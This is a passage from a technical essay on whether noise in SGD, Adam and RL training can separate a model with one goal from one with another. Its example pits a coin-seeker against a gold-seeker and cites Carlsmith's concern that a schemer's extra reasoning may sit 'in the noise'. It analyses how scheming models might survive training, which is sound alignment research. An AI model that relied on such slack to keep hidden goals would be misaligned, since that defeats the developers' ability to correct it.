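Only the part of the gradient that lies along u contributes. If ḡ is the average gradient and Σ is the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients, the ratio for one update is

|u · ḡ| √B ÷ √(uᵀΣu)

This ratio is local. The average slope along the line is the loss gap divided by d, but the slope may be steeper in some places and have the opposite sign in others, and training rarely follows a straight line.

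The total noise can be misleading, even in a network with only two parameters, x and y. Suppose changing x turns one candidate into the other, while y controls something unrelated, such as writing style. The table gives each parameter's average slope and the standard deviation of its slope in one minibatch. The last column divides the length of the average gradient by the square root of the total variance.

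| Case | Slope and noise in x | Slope and noise in y | Ratio along x | Ratio for the whole gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise mostly in y | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Signal mostly in y | 0.001 and 0.1 | 1 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 7 |

When most of the noise is in y, the whole gradient looks a hundred times too noisy to separate the candidates, even though the signal along x is as large as the noise along x. The gradient looks clean when most of the signal is in y, but it then contains almost no usable information about x.

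The gradient noise scale is the total variance of the per-example gradients divided by the squared length of the average gradient. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) note in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that using it to choose batch sizes assumes plain SGD and equal curvature in every direction. On two OLMo language models, it was several orders of magnitude smaller than the largest batch size that still used data efficiently, so it evidently underestimated how many examples were worth averaging over.

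Looking only along u also changes the estimate for policy gradients. Suppose the coin-seeker and the gold-seeker behave differently in a fraction f of episodes, which includes the fraction α where the difference affects the reward. A single parameter sets the probability p that the model acts like the coin-seeker in those episodes. Changing this parameter has no effect on behavior in the remaining episodes, so luck in those episodes adds no noise to it. With an accurate baseline, the average slope is αC·p(1 − p), and the noise per episode is about v√(f·p(1 − p)). The ratio is therefore

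αC √(p(1 − p)B) ÷ (v√f)

In the running example with p = 0.5, this ratio is about 0.14 if the models differ only when there is a cupcake, and about 0.0045 if they differ in every episode. Carlsmith's schemer is closer to the latter, because it does extra reasoning in every episode, and that reasoning is reinforced by any lucky result and discouraged by any unlucky one. The ratio also falls when the model rarely tries one of the behaviors. At p = 0.01 it is a fifth of its value at p = 0.5. Real networks don't have a separate parameter for each goal, so these figures are best used as a guide to which factors matter.

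### The shape of gradient noise

An early result suggested that noise and learning occupy the same few directions. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reported that gradients soon concentrate in the few directions where the loss curves most sharply, and proposed that learning may mostly happen there.

Later experiments contradict the second part. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), image classifiers stopped improving when the researchers restricted updates to the sharpest directions, but improved as usual when they removed those directions. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, found the same in a small text classifier with 2 million parameters. The variance of recent gradients was far higher in the two sharpest directions than elsewhere. Enlarging the updates in those two directions mainly caused loss spikes, while enlarging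 the rest sped up training. *DOME* removed the directions with the most gradient noise from the training of image classifiers. This removed most of the gradient's length, yet the networks learned about as well as before.

Noise in unrelated directions still indirectly hinders training by limiting how large the updates can be. When Zhou and colleagues tripled the whole update instead of only its less noisy part, training diverged.

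The noise follows curvature fairly closely in small networks. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) compared the two along the thousand sharpest directions of single layers. The noise variance grew as a power of the curvature, with an exponent between 1 and 2. With cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, the exponent reached about 1.4. At that value, a direction with 100 times the curvature of another has about 630 times the noise variance.

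Gradients in larger language models also appear very uneven, though the evidence is less direct. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, *Spectra* (2026) found that about 1.5% of the directions in a layer's gradient were 10 to 100 times larger than the rest. Experiments with altered text linked these large components mostly to common grammatical patterns, and the many small ones to finer meanings that depend on context. A difference in goals seems more likely to belong with the finer meanings, though the experiments did not test this. The noise also varies from layer to layer. In a 350-million-parameter LLaMA model, *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* (2025) found much more gradient variance in the last layer than in any other.

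Gradient noise may sometimes be large along the direction between two goals. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) analyzes a simple mathematical model in which a question has several equally valid answers and each training example shows one of them at random. In this model, all of the gradient noise lies along directions that trade one valid answer for another. If two goals differ mainly in which acceptable answer they lead to, the noise could be concentrated along the direction between them, where it makes them hardest to separate. None of these experiments measured the noise along that direction.

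The noise also changes during training. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) found that gradient variance in OLMo2 language models grows with distance from the initial parameters. The test changed the parameters randomly rather than following a training run. A ratio measured early in a run may therefore be wrong later, even if the loss gap stays the same.

### How Adam changes the comparison

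Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain SGD. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. The step is

learning rate × average gradient ÷ √(average squared gradient)

Let μ be the mean of a parameter's minibatch gradient and σ its standard deviation. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MoLS*, show that the average step is then approximately

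learning rate × |μ| ÷ √(μ² + σ²)

When noise dominates, Adam's average step for a parameter is close to the learning rate times |μ|/σ, the parameter's signal-to-noise ratio. Under plain SGD, the average step is the learning rate times |μ|, regardless of σ. Adam divides the signal and the noise by the same number, so it changes how fast the parameter moves but not its signal-to-noise ratio.

Suppose a parameter gets its gradient only from cupcake episodes. If C falls from 0.2 to 0.002, SGD moves the parameter a hundred times more slowly, but Adam moves it at the same speed because C cancels from |μ|/σ, as it did from the paired ratio. The only difference under Adam comes from the small constant that prevents division by zero.

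Adam also helps in the two-parameter example where the noise is mostly in y. Under SGD, the random movement in y is a hundred times larger than in x. Adam makes the two roughly equal and raises the average step in x from 0.01 to 0.71 times the learning rate.

But this works only because x is a single parameter. Suppose turning one candidate into the other requires raising two parameters together, while the large noise pushes them in opposite directions. Each parameter then has a noise of about 0.7, and Adam divides by that, so the average step along the useful direction is 0.014 times the learning rate. That is fifty times smaller than before, although the ratio along that direction is still 1. A goal in a large network probably depends on many parameters that also do other things, so this case is likely more realistic.

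The formula also assumes that the running averages are stable. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) notes that the average of squared gradients covers about twenty updates at one common setting and about a thousand at another. In the running example, a cupcake appears in 40% of batches, which is often enough to keep the average stable at either setting. If α were 0.00001, a cupcake would appear about once in 200 updates, and at the shorter setting its contribution to the average would decay almost to zero before the next one appeared.

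Other optimizers can change the outcome more drastically. Muon rescales each update to a weight matrix so that all the update's independent directions have the same size. Fan and colleagues ran GRPO on the same model and data with AdamW and with Muon. AdamW steadily improved accuracy, while Muon reduced it to almost zero. They attribute the collapse to Muon enlarging directions that contained mostly noise. Predicting how noise will affect a run therefore requires knowing the optimizer as well as the data and the reward.

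### When the ratio is below 1

The ratio meets some of the requirements for a definition of slack. It compares two specified candidates, its units cancel, and developers could measure it if they had both models. It is also easy to misuse, because in the cupcake example it is 0.72, 0.14, 0.009 or 0.0045, depending on the assumptions about pairing and behavior. The version along u is the most relevant to training because it describes the updates themselves.

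But a loss gap can still affect training when its ratio to minibatch noise is below 1. As long as the slope keeps its sign, its effect adds up over the updates, so a gap hidden by noise in one batch can still determine the outcome over many. In the GRPO run with AdamW, for example, accuracy rose steadily even though the gradients were very noisy.

This limits what we can conclude from Carlsmith's worry that the advantages and disadvantages of scheming may be "in the noise". Even if a schemer's extra reasoning raises the loss by only a hundredth of the noise in one batch, training might still remove the schemer, though it might also fail to, for instance because the run ends too soon.

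The ratio also leaves out the prior. In Cheese on a Dish, a ratio computed from the two goals' scores would be the same with one copy of the dish grid or six, although the extra copies made agents much more likely to pursue the dish. Even an accurate ratio of 0.72 doesn't determine whether training will overturn a prior of 20 to 1, because the definition has no rule for converting a ratio into odds.

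## Noise as a temperature that sets the odds between candidates

A particle in a liquid tends to move toward lower energy, while collisions with molecules push it around at random. Over a long time, the temperature and the differences in energy between places determine how often the particle is in each one. SGD combines the same two kinds of movement. *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium* (Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as biased diffusion, in which minibatch noise moves the parameters randomly but steps down the true gradient are more likely than steps up. If the analogy holds, the noise has a temperature, and slack between two candidates depends on the size of the loss gap relative to that temperature.

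### The long-run density

Suppose a network has a single parameter x, and its per-example gradients have the same variance s² at every x. With learning rate η and batch size B, each update moves x by −ηL′(x) on average, plus random noise with variance η²s²/B.

Let p(x) be the probability density of finding the parameter at x after many updates. The gradient carries probability downhill, and the random movement spreads it from crowded regions to emptier ones:

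flow = −ηL′(x)p(x) − (η²s²/2B)p′(x)

In the long run p stops changing, and in one dimension this requires the two parts of the flow to cancel at every point. Setting the total to zero gives

p′(x)/p(x) = −L′(x)/T, where T = ηs²/(2B)

and therefore

p(x) ∝ exp(−L(x)/T)

This is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and T is the noise temperature. T has the same units as the loss, so a loss gap divided by T has no units. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for any number of parameters. The share of time SGD spends near each minimum approximately follows the same formula if the learning rate is small enough and the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction and at every point.

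For two candidates in equally wide wells, the long-run odds in favor of the lower-loss candidate are exp(gap/T). A gap of 0.1T gives odds of 1.1 to 1, a gap of T gives 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 10T gives 22,000 to 1. Slack is then the set of loss gaps not much larger than T. Unlike the per-batch ratio, this definition specifies how large a gap must be to overturn a prior. If the prior odds are 20 to 1 against the lower-loss candidate, for instance because its well is narrower, the gap must be more than 3T for that candidate to be favored.

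### Two wells with a small gap

Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, the gradient variance is 1 and the batch size is 512. T is 0.01/1,024, or about 0.00001. Suppose also that two equally wide wells are one unit apart and their losses differ by 0.0002, the same gap as in the cupcake example. The gap is about 20 times T, so the long-run odds in favor of the better well are about exp(20), or hundreds of millions to one.

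This gap is too small to detect from a single batch. The average slope between the wells is 0.0002, while the slope measured on one minibatch has a standard deviation of 0.044, about 220 times as large. The odds are still far from even because the learning rate is small, so SGD effectively averages over many batches before x moves far.

The exponential also makes the odds very sensitive to T. Developers often add momentum, which carries a share m of each update into the next. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, note that this multiplies the temperature by 1/(1 − m). With m = 0.9, T is ten times higher, and the odds in the example fall from hundreds of millions to 1 down to about 8 to 1.

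### A barrier between the wells

So far the example has assumed that SGD can move freely between the wells. Suppose instead that to get from the worse well to the better one, SGD must cross a barrier where the loss is 0.001 higher than in the worse well. Crossing takes on the order of exp(barrier/T) updates, which here is exp(102), or more than 10⁴⁴. Crossing back takes even longer, about exp(123) updates, because the barrier is 0.0012 high from that side. The ratio of these two times gives the long-run odds of exp(20), but no run will last long enough to reach them, so the model stays in whichever well it enters first.

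*The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) proves upper and lower bounds that confirm this exponential for small learning rates. The paper also reports simulations of SGD on a two-parameter function with three minima, with 500 runs at each learning rate. The logarithm of the time to reach the best minimum grew linearly with 1/η, at close to the predicted slope. Most of the average time came from runs that fell into a deep side well on the way.

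More noise shortens the time needed to cross the barrier, but *From Quantum Tunneling to Classical Optimization through Instantons* (2026) points out that it also widens the long-run distribution, which weakens selection. In the example, crossing within about a million updates requires a temperature of 0.00007, at which the long-run odds in favor of the better well are only 16 to 1. In general, if crossing takes exp(barrier/T) updates, the best odds a run of N updates can reach at a fixed temperature are roughly N raised to the power gap/barrier. When the gap is a fifth of the barrier, a run a thousand times longer improves the odds only fourfold.

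Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, measured such waiting times in a linear network with 170 parameters. The task had two features to learn, and a penalty on large parameters created a well in which the network had learned only one of them. From a random start, the network learned both features in about 10 epochs (passes through the data). When it started in the one-feature well, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then escaped abruptly. Across five learning rates, with 50 runs at each, the logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in 1/T (R² = 0.991).

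The barrier height fits less well, because the slope of that line implies a barrier of about 0.15, fifty times the barrier on the lowest path out of the well. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the difference to the geometry of the other directions in parameter space. But in the standard formula, that geometry multiplies the escape time by a factor that doesn't depend on T, which would shift the line without making it steeper. Another possible cause is the calibration of T, which they based on the trace of the gradient covariance, the sum of the noise in all 170 directions. If the noise along the escape path is a fiftieth of that total, this calibration could make both T and the implied barrier fifty times too large.

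### Runs that end before the odds settle

Large networks may have few high barriers. Huang and Deng review experiments in which separately trained solutions are connected by curved paths along which the loss stays low. They also cite a proof that, in sufficiently large networks of a common type, all the best solutions form one connected region. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) explains that SGD avoids getting trapped behind a barrier if it can always find a path to lower loss on which the loss never rises.

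But the rise in loss along a path has to be small compared with T. A path where the loss rises by only 0.001 might look flat on a plot, but a barrier of that height takes exp(102) updates to cross in the two-well example. The connected solutions in such experiments also solve the same task, and there may be no equally flat path between two candidates with different goals.

Even without a barrier, descending a small slope is slow. In the example, the average movement toward the better well is 0.01 × 0.0002 per update, so covering the distance of 1 takes about 500,000 updates.

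Developers also usually lower the learning rate during a run, which lowers T. Cutting it to a tenth raises the exponent in the crossing time from 102 to 1,024. Huang and Deng compare this to a liquid hardening into glass. The final model may therefore reflect the odds at an earlier, higher temperature, when its parameters could still move between wells.

### Noise that changes with position

The derivation assumed the same gradient variance everywhere. If s² depends on x, the spreading part of the flow becomes −(η²/2B)(s²p)′. Where the loss is flat, s²(x)p(x) is then constant, so a region with twice the gradient variance has half the probability density. One candidate can therefore be more likely than another because its gradients are less noisy, even when the loss gap is zero. The 2024 theorem by Azizian and colleagues also covers varying noise, under which the minimum where SGD spends the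 most time need not have the lowest loss.

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, worked out how the noise varies when the loss is a mean squared error. Near a minimum with curvature h, the per-example gradient variance is about 2hL, so the noise weakens as the loss falls. Putting this into the flow equation gives

p(x) ∝ L(x)^−(1 + B/(ηh))

The odds now depend on the ratio of the two losses instead of their difference. The local temperature is about ηhL/B, so a gap of 0.0002 counts a hundred times as much at a loss of 0.02 as at a loss of 2. The effect should be milder for language models, which never get close to zero loss on varied text because the next word is often unpredictable.

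Barriers change in the same way. Mori and colleagues found that the escape rate depends on a power of the ratio between the loss at the top of the barrier and the loss at the bottom. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) had derived an escape time that grows polynomially with barrier height. The power law makes escape much faster when the barrier is high compared with the loss, but hardly changes it when the barrier is low. At a loss of 2 and a curvature of 0.25, the gradient variance is 1, as in the two-well example, and the power law gives a crossing time of about (2.001/2)^204,800, which is again exp(102).

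Occasional very large gradients might carry the parameters over a barrier in one jump. Huang and Deng report that the escape time would then depend mainly on the width of the well rather than its depth. Researchers disagree about whether gradient noise has this form. In language models, the large gradients may come from the very uneven frequencies of words.

### Whether real networks have a temperature

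*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) cites an earlier result that the long-run distribution follows the training loss only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. Gradient noise in neural networks is much stronger in some directions than in others.

Adhikari and colleagues measured the long-run distribution of the parameters in a seven-parameter regression network. Points with equal loss were not equally probable, and the parameters kept circulating around the minimum instead of only fluctuating. The method of drawing batches made an even larger difference. One version drew each batch independently, while the other used every example once before repeating any, which canceled much of the error over each epoch. With the same learning rate and batch size, the fluctuations measured from epoch to epoch were about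 a hundred times smaller in the second version. Since T is proportional to the square of the fluctuations, this corresponds to a temperature about 10,000 times lower. A linear classifier of handwritten digits showed a similar difference. Training that uses most of its data only once, as language-model pre-training often does, is probably closer to independent draws.

Recent papers don't agree on a formula for the temperature. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) uses the learning rate divided by the batch size, but only by assuming that a long-run distribution exists. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* cites a 2025 study in which the temperature that described training was a nonlinear function of the learning rate.

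The formula for T seems to fail for Adam. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, recorded the gradient noise scale in 433 AdamW training runs of image classifiers, image generators and language models, with up to a billion parameters. Changing the learning rate at a fixed batch size changed the noise scale by almost a factor of ten. But when the researchers chose the best learning rate for each batch size, the runs followed similar curves, which supports an older description of the noise scale as a "temperature of training". In some of the language models and image generators, quadrupling the batch size and doubling the learning rate left the curve almost unchanged. This would halve T = ηs²/(2B) if the gradient variance stayed the same, so under Adam the relevant quantity seems closer to η/√B. The researchers did not test whether any such temperature predicts the odds between two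 solutions.

### The KL penalty as a temperature

In reinforcement learning, developers often set a temperature explicitly. They subtract a penalty from the reward for departing from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before RL. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without it, the model can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit errors in the reward. For a prompt x, the training objective is

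E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x))

Here y is the model's response, r is the reward, π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from π₀.

In the gold-coin environment, a fraction α of episodes contain a cupcake, and going for the coin in those episodes earns C more. Let q be the probability that the reference model goes for the coin there, and p the probability after training. These episodes contribute

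α × [pC − β(p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)))]

to the average objective, apart from a constant. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to p is zero:

α × [C − β(ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)))] = 0

Dividing by α and rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × exp(C/β)

The trained odds are the reference odds times exp(C/β). With C = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the factor is exp(4), or about 55, which turns reference odds of 20 to 1 against the coin into optimal odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favor of it. Differences in reward then count as slack if they are not much larger than β.

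*EXACT* (2026) derives the same result for any number of possible responses. Each response's reference probability is multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, which again gives a Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered a formula that control theorists had derived in the 2000s.

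Under the KL penalty, the rarity of the cupcake episodes cancels out of the optimal odds because α multiplies both the extra reward and the penalty. Rarity affects only how long the model takes to reach the optimum. The gradient is proportional to α, so with plain gradient steps and α = 0.001, training needs about a thousand times as many updates as it would if every episode had a cupcake. A run that ends early could leave the odds close to the reference model's. With the noise temperature T, by contrast, the relevant gap is αC, so making the episodes ten times rarer divides the exponent by ten.

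The cancellation also requires the model to change its behavior in cupcake episodes without changing it elsewhere. Suppose instead that a single parameter controls behavior in a larger fraction f of episodes, most of which reward both behaviors equally. The model then incurs the penalty in all of those episodes but gets the extra reward only in the fraction α of all episodes, and the factor becomes exp(αC/(fβ)). If α = 0.001 and f = 1, this is 1.004 instead of 55, so rarity matters again. Real networks are probably somewhere in between, since they can respond to context but share parameters across situations.

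β sets the odds between behaviors within one model, while T sets the odds between models. A model with odds of 2.7 to 1 in favor of the coin goes for it in 73% of cupcake episodes, which fits neither a pure coin-seeker nor a pure gold-seeker. The formula therefore predicts how often each behavior occurs but doesn't identify the motivation behind it.

Training may also miss the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes PPO as only an approximate way to reach it. As β approaches zero, the optimal distribution concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference model could have produced. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if the network can't represent this distribution, a small β tends to push the network toward an ever narrower set of correct responses. Developers who lower β to reduce slack may lose much of the variety in the reference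 model's behavior.

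## Basin volume and the learning coefficient

The two wells in the temperature example were equally wide. If the worse well were wider, it could hold more of the probability despite its higher loss. Width matters far more in a network with millions of parameters, because the widths in all directions multiply. One can therefore define slack by volume, because a candidate with higher loss can be more probable if many more parameter settings implement it.

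### The volume of a quadratic basin

Suppose the loss near a minimum is quadratic:

L(w) = L₀ + ½(h₁w₁² + h₂w₂² + … + h_d w_d²)

Here wᵢ is the distance from the minimum in direction i, hᵢ is the curvature in that direction, and d is the number of parameters. The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid with half-width √(2ε/hᵢ) in direction i. Its volume is

V(ε) = C_d (2ε)^(d/2) ÷ √(h₁h₂…h_d)

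where C_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that doubling a basin's width in each of N directions multiplies its volume by 2^N. With a million parameters, a basin that is 1% wider in every direction has about 10^4,300 times the volume.

The formula fails if any curvature is zero, because it then divides by zero. Neural networks have many directions with zero curvature, called flat directions. In a common type of network, multiplying one layer's weights by a number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so the loss stays constant along a curve of settings. Flat directions can also come from the data. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits and found that several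 pixels were never used in the test images. The weights attached to those pixels could take any value without affecting the results.

In other directions the loss does rise, but more slowly than a quadratic. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) compares two losses with two parameters, x² + y² and x²y⁴. If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the region where the loss is below ε = 0.0001 has an area of about 0.00008 for the first loss and 0.19 for the second, about 2,400 times as much. Dividing ε by 16 divides the first area by 16 but the second only by about 2.

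The learning coefficient λ measures how fast the volume shrinks. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant. Some minima need an extra logarithmic factor. The coefficient is 1 for x² + y² and ¼ for x²y⁴. In a quadratic basin it is d/2, half the number of parameters, and flat directions lower it. A low coefficient means that the basin keeps much of its volume as the permitted loss falls, so the network needs less precise parameters to implement the solution.

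### Loss against complexity

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe worked out how loss and volume trade off in Bayesian inference. The inference starts from a prior density φ(w) over parameter settings. After n data samples, it gives each setting the weight exp(−nLₙ(w))φ(w), where Lₙ is the average loss on those samples. The loss must be a negative log-probability, as it is in language-model pre-training. The total weight of the region around a candidate is

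Z = ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

and the region's free energy is F = −log Z, so a lower free energy means a more probable candidate. Watanabe's formula for large n is

F ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ log n

where w* is the best setting in the region and log is the natural logarithm.

The first term is the candidate's total loss on the n samples, and the second is a penalty for complexity. A rough argument explains the second term. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n get almost no weight, while those within about 1/n of it get a weight of roughly exp(−nLₙ(w*)). The total weight is therefore about exp(−nLₙ(w*)) × V(1/n), and V(1/n) is cn^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − log c. The formula omits −log c because it doesn't grow with n, and it also omits a term in log log n that is much smaller than λ log n.

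Suppose candidate A has a loss 0.001 higher than candidate B but a learning coefficient 10 lower. The log odds in favor of A are then

10 log n − 0.001n

| Samples (n) | Log odds for A | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.1 | about 10²⁹ to 1 for A |
| 10,000 | 82.1 | about 10³⁵ to 1 for A |
| 100,000 | 15.1 | 3.7 million to 1 for A |
| 117,000 | −0.3 | nearly even |
| 130,000 | −12.2 | 200,000 to 1 for B |

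A is favored up to about 117,000 samples, and then the preference changes abruptly. If the loss gap were 0.0001 instead, the change would come at about 1.4 million samples.

The loss gap and the two learning coefficients are not enough to predict the crossover in a large network, because the terms that the formula drops can shift it substantially. Prior odds of 20 to 1 would shift it by only about 3%. But if A's basin were also 1% wider than B's in each of a million directions, the log odds for A would rise by 9,950 and the crossover would move from 117,000 samples to about 10 million, even though neither learning coefficient would change.

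### What n means in a training run

In Bayesian inference, n is the number of independent data samples. Gradient descent never computes the Bayesian distribution, so nothing in the algorithm corresponds directly to n. Researchers often use training time in its place, because networks in several small experiments moved from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones during training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends Watanabe's formula to reinforcement learning, acknowledges that this substitution is a conjecture.

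Even if the conjecture is right, n could count either training examples or updates. With a batch size of 512, the crossover at n = 117,000 comes after about 230 updates if n counts examples, and 512 times later if n counts updates.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) draws a parallel between SGD and Bayesian sampling for the idealized noise that gives odds of exp(gap/T), where T is the noise temperature. Under that noise, 1/T would take the place of n. In the two-well example, 1/T is about 102,000, which favors A by roughly 400,000 to 1. Because 1/T does not depend on the length of the run, lowering the learning rate could cause the crossover but training longer could not.

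### Measuring volume

Lau and colleagues estimate the learning coefficient by measuring how much the loss rises near a trained network. A sampler starts at the trained parameters w* and takes gradient steps with added random noise, while a weak pull toward w* keeps it nearby. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the way − loss at w*), with β = 1/log n

In a quadratic basin, random movement in each direction raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ). With d directions, the estimate is d/2, which is the correct value. A flat direction adds nothing, since moving along it doesn't raise the loss.

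Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, for which mathematicians have derived the true coefficients. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. For ordinary networks the true values are unknown, so they recommend comparing estimates between similar models instead of relying on a single number. In an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower coefficients. The same changes raise the noise temperature, so the result fits the idea that volume matters more, relative to loss, when training is noisier.

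Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself. Starting from the trained parameters, they pick a random direction and search for the distance r at which the network's behavior has changed by a set amount. The volume is proportional to the average of r^d over all directions. A few directions with very large r contribute almost all of this average, and random sampling nearly always misses them, which can make the estimate millions of orders of magnitude too small. They reduce this error by using Adam's running average of squared gradients to sample flatter directions more often, then correcting for the uneven sampling. They also avoid infinite volumes by weighting each parameter setting by its probability under the distribution used to initialize the network.

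For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate a one in 10^360,000,000 chance that a randomly drawn network would behave nearly the same, meaning an average KL divergence below 0.01.

Comparing two candidates requires subtracting one such exponent from the other. A 1% error in an exponent is 3.6 million in base 10, or 8.3 million in natural logarithms. With a loss gap of 0.001, offsetting that error would take 8.3 billion samples. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

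The method can still detect large differences. The researchers trained one image classifier normally and poisoned another by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network fit its training data but generalized worse, and it ended with a smaller volume than the normal one. Its volume had been larger earlier in training, and the order reversed only after about 30,000 steps.

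### Transformers that learn a general solution first

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which a network learns one solution and later replaces it with a more accurate one. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of 16 examples. Each example is a list x of eight random numbers and a value y, which is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The examples in a sequence share the same eight hidden weights, and the network must predict each y from its x and the earlier examples.

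The hidden weights for each sequence come from a fixed set of M tasks, which the researchers drew in advance from a Gaussian distribution. There are two good solutions. The general one, ridge regression, estimates the weights from the examples and assumes they could be any draw from the Gaussian, so it also works on new tasks. The specialized one averages the M memorized tasks according to how well each fits the examples. The specialized solution has the lower loss on the training data for every finite M, but its advantage shrinks as M grows.

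The transformers had two layers and 2.65 million parameters, and trained with Adam for 150,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences. They ended close to the specialized solution with 128 tasks or fewer, close to the general one with 362 or more, and in between with 182 or 256.

For 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression and then rose again as the networks specialized. The turning point came later when there were more tasks:

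| Tasks (M) | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 |
| 32 | 3,180 |
| 64 | 9,200 |
| 128 | 14,700 |

A run with 64 tasks that stopped at step 9,200 would have produced a fairly general model, although the same network could reach a lower training loss by specializing. This is slack in the sense that training ends at a higher-loss solution because the run is short.

Carroll and colleagues explain the pattern with Watanabe's formula. When there are few tasks, the specialized solution has both a lower loss and a lower learning coefficient, so the formula favors it over ridge regression from the start. With more tasks, memorizing them takes a more complex network, and the loss gap shrinks. The formula then favors the general solution at first and the specialized one later. Their measurements support this account. The estimated coefficient of the specialized networks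 rose with the number of tasks, M, and overtook that of the general solution near the value of M where the temporary general phase first appeared.

The evidence is qualitative because the researchers did not calculate when each switch should occur. That calculation would require choosing how to measure training time. The choice matters because the learning rate rose steadily during the first 50,000 steps, and all the turning points in the table fall within that period. Between 16 and 128 tasks, the turning point comes 5.7 times later when time is measured in steps, but 33 times later when it is measured by the sum of the learning rates over those steps.

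Two results don't fit the theory well. The estimated coefficient of the specialized solution stopped rising above 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks only approximated that solution. The formula implies that the specialized solution should eventually be favored for any finite number of tasks, but networks trained on 362 or more tasks never switched to it. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations, including that the networks had too little capacity, trained too briefly or lost the ability to change late in training. Another possibility is that gradient descent doesn't follow the Bayesian rule.

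### Does gradient descent favor larger volumes?

The strongest evidence that it does comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each setup, stopped each one when it classified all its training examples correctly, and recorded its answers on a test set. They counted networks with the same answers as the same function, then estimated how often each function would appear among randomly drawn networks that fit the training data. These estimates closely matched the frequencies among the trained networks across several types of network and several datasets, for Adam as well as SGD. The estimates relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

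Smaller studies have found similar results. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, measured volumes for a network that classified points on spirals, and found that the low-loss solutions with the most volume had high test accuracy. *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (2018) reports that SGD found minima with more volume than gradient descent did, whether gradient descent had no noise or equal noise in all directions. Given enough time, gradient descent with equal noise should sample solutions according to their loss and volume, so SGD may favor volume even more than a Bayesian sampler would.

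Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a clear difference between SGD and random sampling. They revisited a study by Chiang and colleagues in which randomly drawn networks that fit the training data seemed to generalize about as well as networks trained with SGD. Peleg and Hein used 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the earlier study's initial weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for random sampling. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The earlier weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as the network classified the training images correctly, which left almost no gradient to improve it further.

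Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, because Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples while more favorable experiments had used many more. They estimated volumes with a random walk that avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often, which lets it reach very rare networks. The results for their basic network on handwritten digits were:

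| Training images | Random sampling | Full-data gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
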